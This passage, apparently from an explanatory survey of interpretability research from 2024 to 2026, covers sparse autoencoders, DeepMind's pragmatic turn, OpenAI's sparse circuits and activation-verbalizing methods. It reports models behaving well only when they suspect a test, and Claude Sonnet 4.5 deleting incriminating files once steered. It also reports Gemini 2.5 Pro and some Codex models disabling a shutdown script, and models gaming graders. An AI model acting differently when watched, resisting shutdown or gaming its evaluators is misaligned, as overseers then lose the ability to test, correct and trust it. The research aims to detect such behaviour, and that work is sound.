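The autoencoders' contribution was real, but this makes it less valuable. Marks's earlier work on biographies also succeeded, but a method that needed fewer resources then did much of the same job. The three-to-one result is also poor evidence for interpretability specifically, because the losing team lacked the training data as well as the model's internals. In 2026, Anthropic researchers returned to the same model with a method that describes activations in words. Their automated auditors found the cause without seeing the training data, so access to that data can't explain their success.

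The game came closer than anything else Anthropic had done to an outcome Casper had thought unlikely, in which researchers would find and fix a harmful behaviour better than existing methods could. But the game only tested finding the behaviour, and plain search worked well enough that it is doubtful the autoencoders did better.

Casper's criticism may be indirectly linked to the project through Marks, who led it. When Casper wrote in May 2024 that Anthropic had not shown its autoencoders to be useful, his one example of good recent work on practical tasks was the paper with the biographies, which Marks had led at Northeastern University. Marks then brought the same interest in practical tests to Anthropic. A lab can change its research by hiring someone who already agrees with its critics, and a change made this way would not show up in citations.

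### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from suspicion

The auditing game used a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. In September 2025, Anthropic used interpretability to audit the internals of a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model's safety report, describes this as the first such audit of a frontier model, as far as Anthropic knew.

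Autoencoders helped the researchers choose the subject. They trained one on a version of the model from partway through its later training, then looked for latents that became more active by the end of training. On tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, several of the largest increases were in latents for fake, fictional or machine-generated text. This suggested that the model had become more inclined to represent these scenarios as artificial. The model's answers were a much simpler clue, because they increasingly described the scenarios that way.

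The researchers wanted to know whether the model behaved well because it suspected a test. In 100 invented scenarios, it mentioned the possibility of a test more than 80 percent of the time and never misbehaved. The researchers then subtracted 14 directions connected with this suspicion from the model's activations. Ten were latents, with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were ordinary steering vectors, each made from a single pair of prompts. One pair consisted of "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

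Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Subtracting some of them also made it misbehave, 8 to 9 percent of the time for the most effective direction and 0 to 5 percent for most of the others. In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete files that would incriminate it. After the researchers subtracted a vector for being in a test, it completed its routine work and deleted the files.

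A large enough push in any direction might have confused the model, as seems to have happened in one of the unlearning experiments by Farrell and colleagues. Anthropic's researchers checked this by subtracting ten random latents at the same strength as the chosen ones. Subtracting the random latents reduced talk of tests by less and caused no misbehaviour. The chosen directions may still have contained something about ethics as well as tests, but the prompts in the four pairs don't mention good or bad conduct.

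The 8 percent figure is the peak on one set of scenarios. The same method produced misbehaviour in one or a few of 50 cases on a test of whether the model would sabotage research, and in none on a test involving financial crime. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 percent of the 100 invented scenarios without any steering. So awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement between the two models, but probably not all of it.

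Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that the best direction in this case came from a single pair of prompts, despite the effort the field had put into autoencoders. The team added that a year earlier it would have expected autoencoders to make this kind of steering easier. Nanda made the same point in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

Anthropic's own account is more favourable to the latents. In a further experiment, an automated auditor held long conversations with the model, and two directions stood out for increasing several kinds of worrying behaviour. One came from a pair of prompts, and the other was the latent for fake or suspicious content. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers gave all the latents the same length but let the lengths of the prompt-pair vectors vary, and they adjusted the strengths by trial and error. One direction may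 have had a larger effect than another partly because it was applied more strongly.

Even so, a vector made from two sentences and a subtraction did at least as well as latents from a trained dictionary. This agrees with what Wu, Arora and colleagues had reported in *AxBench* eight months earlier about steering vectors made from average activations. Anthropic does not give *AxBench*, or any criticism of autoencoders, as a reason for including simple vectors in the audit, and its researchers had been making such vectors since at least May 2024. In the same part of the report, they do credit Goodfire, an interpretability company, with a technique for exaggerating the differences between two versions of a model.

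The researchers also worked in the order that DeepMind's team had recommended in March. Before they knew what to look for, they used an autoencoder to explore what had changed, and once they had a specific question, they tried simple vectors as well as latents. Anthropic could have learned this from DeepMind, but people who use both tools every day would probably arrive at it by themselves.

### Autoencoders in 2026

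In June 2026, more than a year after DeepMind's cutback, Anthropic was still publishing research on sparse autoencoders and called them "a valuable tool" for studying safety-relevant behaviour in its models. Its researchers typically start from a conversation in which a model did something worrying and look through the active latents for an explanation. They can then use those latents as probes to check other conversations.

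The same post describes how awkward this is. An autoencoder works on one token at a time, so even a short conversation can produce thousands of active latents, many of them about grammar or particular words. Kevin Der and colleagues, in Anthropic's programme for visiting researchers, tried averaging the activations over a whole turn before training the autoencoder. To use invented figures, if 100 latents are active on each token of a 500-token answer, an ordinary autoencoder leaves 50,000 activations to read, while the averaged version leaves 100.

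In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answers 95. The strongest latents in the ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent in the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an auditor would want to know.

The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the two kinds of autoencoder on a larger set of turns. It preferred the averaged latents as a complete description 77 percent of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn from ten using only the latents, it succeeded 74 percent of the time with the averaged latents and 95 percent with the ordinary ones, which often preserve exact words. These tests compare the autoencoders only with each other. An auditor choosing a tool would also want to know how they compare with asking a language model to read the conversation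 and describe what went wrong.

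## December 2025: DeepMind gives up full reverse-engineering, and others defend it

Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back on one technique in March 2025, and in December it gave up the goal behind it, which was to reverse-engineer neural networks completely or nearly so. The team had reasoned that a general understanding of how models work would eventually help to make them safe. Now it wanted to choose particular safety problems and use whatever worked on them, an approach it called pragmatic interpretability. The researchers asked themselves whether they were just giving up, and answered, "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes". But they no longer thought that anyone needed a near-complete account of a model to prepare for artificial general intelligence.

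OpenAI and DeepMind had access to the same published criticism but moved in opposite directions. In November, OpenAI had published research aimed at full reverse-engineering, the goal DeepMind was abandoning, and one of its authors wrote a defence of that goal within days of DeepMind's post.

### Choosing a task and trying the simple thing first

The new method begins with what DeepMind's team calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would clearly help if researchers reached it. One example is stopping models from behaving differently during tests. The models that matter most for this goal don't exist yet, so researchers choose a proxy task on a current model. For example, they can take a model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test and try to suppress that detection, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers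 that they were closer to the North Star.

The task can also mislead researchers. For example, a lie detector might react only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such statements but miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal.

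Researchers on some projects find their proxy task only at the end. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, in a MATS project that the team supervised, compared a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary model its developers had started from. The two models mostly predicted the same next tokens. They differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the ordinary model continued fairly well. They guessed that it could backtrack but was bad at judging when to do so. To test this, they had the ordinary model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

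If a project can't produce a test like that, the team recommends dropping it. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and suggests extending that deadline at most once. Jack Lindsey, whose small team at Anthropic did the Sonnet 4.5 work, is warier of objective tasks and uses them mainly as a final check. The Sonnet 4.5 work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. DeepMind's researchers accept Lindsey's approach for people with his judgement and early access to new models, but doubt that it suits most of their readers.

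The team also wants researchers to try prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning before they build anything complicated. Mechanistic interpretability used to mean looking inside a model in order to understand it. The team now also counts work that does only one of the two, such as using a probe as an alarm without understanding it, or explaining a model's behaviour without looking inside.

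The team's main evidence for this approach is its own experience in 2024, when it thinks it made "significant tactical errors". It kept reducing reconstruction error although nobody knew how small the error had to be for any particular purpose. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year. Casper published his list of practical tests during that period, in May 2024, which suggests that hearing the advice was not enough to change the team's approach.

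### The model that resisted shutdown

The team's best example of a simple method is its investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model. In the test, the model works on easy maths problems in a command-line terminal, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it learns that requesting the next problem will lead to its shutdown. It can see the shutdown script and sometimes disables it, even when the instructions include "please let us shut you down". This looks like the self-preservation that safety researchers have long worried about.

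Nanda described the investigation to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in July 2025. Rajamanoharan read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and found two recurring ideas. One was that the model's job was to finish ten problems, which a shutdown would prevent. The other was that the script might be the real puzzle, because the problems were so easy and the situation so odd.

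A model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. In another study that Nanda described, researchers asked models whether magnesium or aluminium has the bigger atomic number, then asked again with the names in the opposite order. The models sometimes contradicted themselves, and argued for each answer without mentioning the order of the names. The team therefore used Gemini's reasoning to form hypotheses, then tested them by changing the prompt.

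If the model resisted shutdown because it wanted to survive, a threat to delete it should make it resist more. If it was confused about which instruction took priority, telling it should end the resistance. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance fell to zero. In another version, they warned the model that once it had finished, they would wipe the machine, delete the model and install a better one. The model didn't resist in that version either.

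They stopped there without ever looking inside the model. Nanda called this "slightly embarrassing for the fancy mech interp techniques". The result may not hold for other models. Palisade Research, an outside group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even after the clarification. DeepMind's team couldn't examine those models, so it could only guess that training on code had made the models seek out anything resembling a coding puzzle.

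The researchers no longer assume that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. People can misread an experiment on a model's internals as easily as they can misread its answers. Nanda gave Wiblin an example from research by David Bau's group, which edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, the model gave directions to Rome. The new fact seemed to have replaced the old one, but the edit may only have drowned out the old fact. Later researchers found that mentioning the Eiffel Tower before asking where Barack Obama was born could make such a model answer "Rome".

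### Why the team changed its mind

DeepMind's team cites better models as one of its main reasons for giving up full reverse-engineering. Models now do things that earlier ones didn't, such as recognising tests and gaming the way developers grade them, so researchers can study these problems directly. Researchers have also become better at training models with a known fault to practise on. But the behaviour that matters now often involves long reasoning and using software tools, which the older interpretability methods handle badly.

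The other reason is disappointment with the progress of ambitious interpretability. Larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error, and the error showed no sign of disappearing. Researchers also ran into self-repair, in which the rest of a model compensates when they switch off one part. If the model's score barely drops as a result, they may wrongly conclude that the part hardly mattered. The team doesn't rule out that full reverse-engineering could work with more time and money.

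The researchers' argument depends only partly on urgency. They put weight on artificial general intelligence arriving within a few years, but say they would still want quick feedback if it were 20 years away.

The DeepMind team thanks nine people by name for making these points earlier and influencing its thinking. It describes three of them, Stephen Casper, Jacob Steinhardt and Buck Shlegeris, as outside the companies building artificial general intelligence. Chris Potts is at Stanford, and Lawrence Chan and Ryan Greenblatt have worked for nonprofit research groups. Jack Lindsey and Sam Marks work at Anthropic, another AI company, and Been Kim has long worked at Google.

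This is documented influence, but the team doesn't say which argument came from whom, or what any of them changed. The team also thanks people with rather different opinions of the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts defends interpretability against the charge that it has produced no major innovations. He cites practical results, such as better designs for language models, and so partly accepts the pragmatic standard even while defending the field.

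The team credits Rohin Shah, who works on safety at DeepMind, with "being right about many of these points well before we were". So someone inside the company had argued for this view for years, yet the team still spent much of 2024 on reconstruction error. Critics inside and outside DeepMind probably prepared its researchers to see what their failed experiments meant, but the experiments seem to have changed their minds. Nanda's view had changed well before December. Introducing the July interview, Wiblin said Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

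A suspicious reader might think that Google wanted more useful research from the team, but the researchers deny that they were trying to prove themselves useful to the company. They say that they have a lot of autonomy and simply think this is the best approach, and they point out that Shlegeris, Casper and Steinhardt have argued for something similar. That is a fair reply, because those three reached their view without needing to please Google, but it can't show that the team felt no pressure. Because outside agreement helps answer the suspicion, DeepMind also has a reason to emphasise it.

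One commenter, who claimed to have doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly because "most people pivot quietly". The commenter also thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable and blamed a habit of deferring to admired researchers.

### OpenAI tries to build a readable network

Sparse autoencoders try to untangle the activations of a model that has already been trained. OpenAI's researchers instead tried to train a less tangled model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a model's weights, the learned strengths of its connections, to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each part of the network after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread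 a concept over many other neurons.

The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. To find the circuit responsible for a task, they removed as much of the model as they could without letting its loss rise above 0.15, which is the loss a model gets if it always gives the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. They replaced each part they removed with its average activation. On average, the circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

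One task is to end a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues could draw the whole circuit, which has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another's output is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type, so the model writes the matching mark.

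A harder task is to predict whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two. The model apparently averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. To use invented numbers, two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so the model could output two closing brackets whenever the average is above 0.15. But two open brackets in 50 tokens give only 0.04. If this account is right, the model should get long nested lists wrong.

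The long list caused the mistake even with the rest of the network restored, and the same trick worked on ordinary models of similar ability. An extra open bracket in a comment above a simple list caused the opposite mistake. DeepMind's team lists handmade inputs of this kind among its acceptable proxy tasks, so OpenAI's ambitious research passed a kind of test that a pragmatist would accept.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) called the work "a very ambitious bet". In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao wrote of the method's "terrible cost" and regarded training new models as a drawback he accepted to get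 clean circuits.

OpenAI hopes to avoid some of the cost by using a sparse model to explain an existing one. Its researchers trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", small networks that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark where it should have written a double one. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

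### Do the small circuits show what the model does?

Within three months, an outsider had found a serious problem with the way OpenAI extracted its circuits. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, published in February 2026 by Jacob Drori of Anthropic's fellowship programme, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, and that these look understandable. Drori then looked for a circuit that shouldn't exist, for a nonsensical task in which the model had to follow a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. About 30 parts of the model were enough to do this with over 95 percent accuracy, while an ordinary version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about 10.

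In another test, the model completed sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The two names in the examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could copy the gender of the first name or choose the opposite of the second. Both rules give "him" for Leo and Mia. If the names are Leo and Alex, both male in this data, the first rule still gives "him" but the second gives "her". The full model was right 81 percent of the time on such sentences, so it must mostly have used something like the first rule. Many of the extracted circuits used the second and were almost always wrong.

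Drori's criticism applies to the method of removing parts, and he didn't think it counted much against sparse training. He had set the removed parts to zero, while OpenAI set them to their average values. In hindsight, he thought using averages might have given more faithful circuits. But those circuits would have been larger, with around 100 parts for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. So the small circuits may be small partly because they leave out what the model really does.

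OpenAI's researchers had already written that their test of faithfulness was imperfect and that a stricter one would be necessary. One commenter on Drori's post, possibly one of these researchers, praised the work and mentioned getting a different result in "our experiments". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim have continued the research, arguing in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) that people can make sense of even single weights in such models.

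OpenAI did not publicly present its work on sparse networks as a response to outside critics. Its announcement names no critic and doesn't mention the disappointing comparisons of autoencoders with simpler methods. In the paper, the researchers thank several people from other organisations, including Nanda, Marks and Bushnaq, for discussion and feedback, but don't give their criticism as a reason for the work. They criticise earlier methods on technical grounds, saying that these methods produce readable circuits by hiding complicated computations that researchers only partly understand, so a circuit may reflect the method as well as the model. Both critics of autoencoders and researchers at the labs had made similar points, and OpenAI doesn't indicate whether it learned this from anyone else.

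### The case for full understanding

Gao replied to the pragmatists on 5 December in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he described as his own opinion and not necessarily his team's. He argued that understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a scheming model and an honest one might give the same answers on every test. DeepMind's team could settle the shutdown case with prompts because confusion and self-preservation predicted different actions. Gao compared behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. With a debugger, a programmer can see the program's whole state and may notice several wrong assumptions at once.

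He also expected future AI to differ a good deal from today's. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working. He wrote that many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that the people using them are only hoping they last long enough.

DeepMind's researchers had complained that ambitious research lacks good feedback. Gao disagreed, since researchers can, for instance, write an explanation of when a neuron activates, replace its real activations with those the explanation predicts, and measure how much worse the model gets. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests so far. Gao took this to mean that the field has plenty of room to improve and can move to stricter tests as it does. A pragmatist could just as reasonably conclude that the goal is far away.

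As evidence of progress, Gao compared OpenAI's new circuits with a well-known circuit from 2022 that explained how a model works out whom a sentence refers to. The 2022 circuit involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. The new circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao conceded that the comparison is uneven, because the new circuits come from models his team had trained to be readable. He hoped the field could next produce a fully readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and learn from it how to make a readable GPT-2.

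The first commenter doubted that full understanding was possible even in principle, because a model absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, a researcher would have to rule out anything elsewhere in the model that might change the answer. If the aim is only to give better-supported answers than other methods do, the commenter didn't see how this differed from pragmatic interpretability. The commenter still wanted most of the research to continue.

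Another reader made an argument for Gao's side that may be better. Safety researchers often look for a warning signal in a model and then change the model until the signal disappears. The more aggressively they do this, the more likely the problem is to persist without triggering the signal. Someone who understood the cause could correct it directly. DeepMind's reply to Gao's side is that ambitious methods are welcome if they produce results on a proxy task, but that doesn't help much if the benefit appears only with models that nobody can study yet.

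### Curiosity and its critics

Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, defended a different kind of ambition. He had commented on a draft of DeepMind's post, and the organisers of an interpretability workshop at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, asked him to respond to it. His response, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), compared the field to glassmaking in seventeenth-century Venice. Lenses helped people read, and merchants wanted telescopes for spotting ships. Galileo pointed a telescope at the sky without any practical reason and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thought AI gives people their first chance to take apart another example of intelligence, and that they should use that chance to ask what thinking is.

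A reader objected that Galileo was trying to settle a long-standing argument about the planets, not just being idly curious. Bau agreed and changed the text. The corrected story is closer to DeepMind's position than the original, since Galileo had a question and a way to recognise the answer. But he would probably have failed a requirement to show within two weeks that his observations helped with something people needed.

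A commenter called Richard made the sharpest version of this objection under DeepMind's post. He argued that asking in advance how research will have an impact steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change, especially before they had developed them. He also thought that much of AI safety had stopped trying to solve the main problem, although he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than most of that work.

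Another commenter, Rohin (apparently Rohin Shah of DeepMind), replied that nearly all progress comes from gradual improvements. Some people sincerely believe that such improvements can greatly reduce the danger from AI, and he wanted Richard to argue with that belief instead of treating it as surrender. They ended up closer to agreement, with Richard accepting that engineering could reduce the risk, though he thought this would depend on luck.

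DeepMind's team had already partly conceded the point. It wrote that undirected research might well produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it, though its own members disagreed about how much to do. But it argued that curiosity-driven work already attracts too many researchers, because they enjoy it. The team had no count of researchers to support this, and it admitted that it found it hard to tell whether full reverse-engineering in particular was overcrowded.

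The compromise has critics too. They argue that looking inside a model takes extra work, but under DeepMind's rules, researchers who do it compete on results with those who don't. Research that teaches them something about the model but performs worse than a simple prompt may then be hard to sustain. After a few rounds of this, the critics fear, a better score will be the only kind of progress anyone recognises. Their example is the method by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic that describes activations in words. It may be useful, but it can describe things the activation doesn't contain, and nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description.

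DeepMind's rules are a little less strict than this suggests. Researchers who claim a better method have to show that it beats simpler ones, but those who claim to understand something only have to make a correct, non-obvious prediction. The list-bracket experiment would meet the second standard. Still, the team thinks most useful contributions to safety will be better methods, so the stricter rule would apply to most of the work.

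*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, another December response, took a middle position. It agreed with the pragmatists that researchers need to ground their work in real behaviour and data, but said that both visions were missing something.

### What DeepMind's team did next

By July 2026 the team had put its new approach into practice. Shah and Farquhar report that getting the team's misuse probes into Google's live systems was complicated because it affected many parts of the company's infrastructure. They say people started early enough because of Google's safety framework.

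The shutdown investigation grew into what the team calls model forensics, in which researchers try to establish whether suspicious behaviour comes from bad intent or has a harmless explanation. Nanda had argued for this work partly because it would make DeepMind's safety researchers more credible. He told Wiblin that the company is more likely to believe their warnings if they also say when an alarming demonstration is harmless. The team has since supervised outside projects on the subject. DeepMind's wider safety group has also built an automated system that tests models for sabotage and tries to find the cause of any it detects.

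The team's third line of work compares versions of a model. The team developed AI agents that examine a model before and after a change and quickly report to safety researchers how its behaviour differs. Several of DeepMind's projects on aligning Gemini have used these agents. In earlier, less formal work, the team read through records of Gemini 3 Pro's training and found some awareness of being tested and odd signs of frustration, including the sentence "My trust in reality is fading".

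Shah and Farquhar list these as achievements without measuring how much safer they have made Google's models. Some of them also depend on reading a model's reasoning, which works only while models reason in words. Shah and Farquhar argue that on hard tasks a model has to write down its reasoning to succeed, so the text should contain the information that matters. But future designs might do more of that reasoning in numbers that people can't read. One of the interpretability team's main goals is to prepare for such models, which is partly why it has studied DiffusionGemma, an experimental Google model. OpenAI had cited the same risk as a reason for its sparse networks, warning that relying entirely on readable reasoning would be "a brittle strategy".

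## 2026: Anthropic invites outside reviewers before it publishes

If future models do less of their reasoning in words, safety researchers will have to read it from activations. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods for turning an activation into words. Most of the outside criticism of the first, the natural language autoencoder, came after its publication in May. Anthropic showed outside experts a draft of the paper on the second, the Jacobian lens, before publishing it in July, and released their comments with it. Two of the experts marked the findings that reached them after they had first drafted their comments, so there is an unusually clear record of outsiders changing a lab's paper.

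### Describing an activation in English

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from latents, and a person then has to work out what each latent means. A natural language autoencoder rebuilds it from a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer (AV), receives an activation and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor (AR), sees only the description and tries to produce the original numbers. Training minimizes the average squared error:

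$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\right], \quad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $z$ is the text. The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the score kept rising. Anthropic's researchers prevented this with a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to write these guesses and the reconstructor to turn them back into activations. The warm start gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8.

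The method helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. In one case the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the user's message gave any plausible hint of it. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" language from faulty training examples. They looked for such examples and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

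They also returned to the auditing game, in which a model secretly tries to please automated graders. Automated auditors found the cause of this behaviour more often with a natural language autoencoder than without one. Sparse autoencoders trained on generic text did not reliably help. But when the auditors could search only the documents from the model's first stage of training, plain search did well and the natural language autoencoder was almost a distraction. It also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditors found.

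Two details of the setup favoured the new method. The researchers added a clause to the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it already had the relevant knowledge in its weights, and its descriptions may have come partly from that knowledge rather than from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it makes the descriptions weaker evidence of what a particular activation contains.

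Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to make things up. When the text is about a Korean dynasty, for example, a description might name a historical source that the text never mentions. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a statement more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. They also thank reviewers of an early version and say they used the feedback, but don't specify what they changed in response.

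### Good reconstruction from false statements

A group in the MATS programme tested how much the result depends on Claude's initial guesses. The group used Anthropic's code on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a fifth as many documents. In one version, the group required Claude's guesses to be false. After the full training, this version scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary one, even though an AI judge rated 99.3 percent of its statements about the text implausible.

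In the colour example, the verbalizer could write "strongly green" for the red activation (2, 0), and the reconstructor could learn to turn "strongly green" into (2, 0). The reconstruction would then be perfect even though the description is false.

The real versions probably relied on something less strange. Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when it had to invent everything else. The group trained another version only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the end of the text, and that version scored 0.67. So most of the score may come from saying where the text stops, and little from whether the rest of the guess is true.

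Training removed some of the verbalizer's bad habits. When the group added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to all of Claude's guesses, the verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 training steps. A sentence that is always the same takes up space without giving the reconstructor any information. False statements that vary with the text can still carry information, so training is less likely to remove them.

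The ordinary version also did badly, with only 7.6 percent of its statements plausible after training, down from 21 percent after the warm start. Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. About 64 percent of its statements about themes and about a quarter of those about details were correct, so results from the small model may overstate the problem. But Anthropic's version had a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, which is another reason not to use that score as a measure of truth.

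Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the test. Its researchers had already written that the loss does not reward faithful descriptions, but the size of the effect is harder to dismiss. They had reported that descriptions became more informative during training while the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat, whereas on the small model, training made the statements less true.

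Eight months before Anthropic's paper, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) questioned whether such descriptions reveal anything beyond the text the model has just read, in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their general tests. Their auditing game is a stronger answer to the criticism, because auditors who could already talk to the model did better when they also had the descriptions.

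Later outside research is mixed. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction tests whether a text is enough to identify an activation, and that a text can pass this test while describing the activation wrongly. Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, had early evidence for this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but that linear probes classified the same activations better.

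*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports a favourable result. An autoencoder described how the activations of models hiding a secret word differed from the original model's, and its descriptions revealed the word for most of these models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different reward, which limits the growth of invented statements during training.

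### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs no second model to write descriptions. It gives a ranked list of words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute it in three steps:

1. For an activation at a middle layer, work out how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. The resulting table of effects is called a Jacobian.
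2. Average these tables over many tokens in a thousand ordinary texts.
3. Multiply a new activation by the average table, then apply the model's usual last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

In symbols:

$$J = \text{average of } \frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x_t} \text{ over texts and pairs of tokens with } s \geq t$$

$$\text{lens}(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J x)\big)$$

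Here $x_t$ is the activation at the chosen middle layer for token $t$, and $y_s$ is the final layer's activation for token $s$, which is either $t$ or a later token. $W$ holds the weights of the model's last step, norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging matters because a change might make the model output "Paris" in one text for reasons specific to that text. The average over a thousand texts is closer to a general tendency to output the word.

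An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies the last step directly to the middle layer. This works only if the middle and final layers store concepts in the same way. Suppose the final layer uses the colour arrows, with red at (1, 0), but a middle layer stores red as (0, 1). Comparing (0, 1) with the arrows gives 0 for red, 0.87 for green and −0.87 for blue, so the logit lens outputs "green". If the average Jacobian swaps the two numbers, the J-lens converts (0, 1) to (1, 0) and outputs "red".

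Each token in the vocabulary thus has its own direction at each layer, so the directions resemble a dictionary whose latents are already labelled. Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that can be built from a few of these directions the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in a layer, but seems to matter a lot for some kinds of reasoning. While Claude works out (4+17)×2+7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appear in the J-space in order. When the researchers replaced "ant" with "spider" there during a question about legs, the answer changed from 6 to 8.

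Other abilities hardly depended on it. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" as Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

This division reminded Anthropic's researchers of global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in which many specialised brain processes run without awareness, and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once. They argue that the J-space plays a similar role, but they don't claim that Claude has the brain's full architecture, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. They acknowledge that the J-lens can only name concepts that fit into a single token, although they have extensions for longer phrases.

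### What Dehaene and Naccache asked for

Anthropic invited comments from three groups and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the version of workspace theory that inspired much of the work. They exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in late May and early June. They write that the paper was still changing, "partly in response to our queries", and put the later findings in italics.

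| Their question | What the added analysis found |
|---|---|
| Do concepts enter the J-space all at once, as stimuli seem to enter human awareness? | When the evidence is ambiguous, early layers represent the ambiguity, but the J-space in later layers quickly settles on one possibility |
| Is its capacity, about 25 concepts, much larger than human working memory, at three or four items? | The 25 overlap. They form one or two coherent ideas per layer, about six in all, and change abruptly with the topic |
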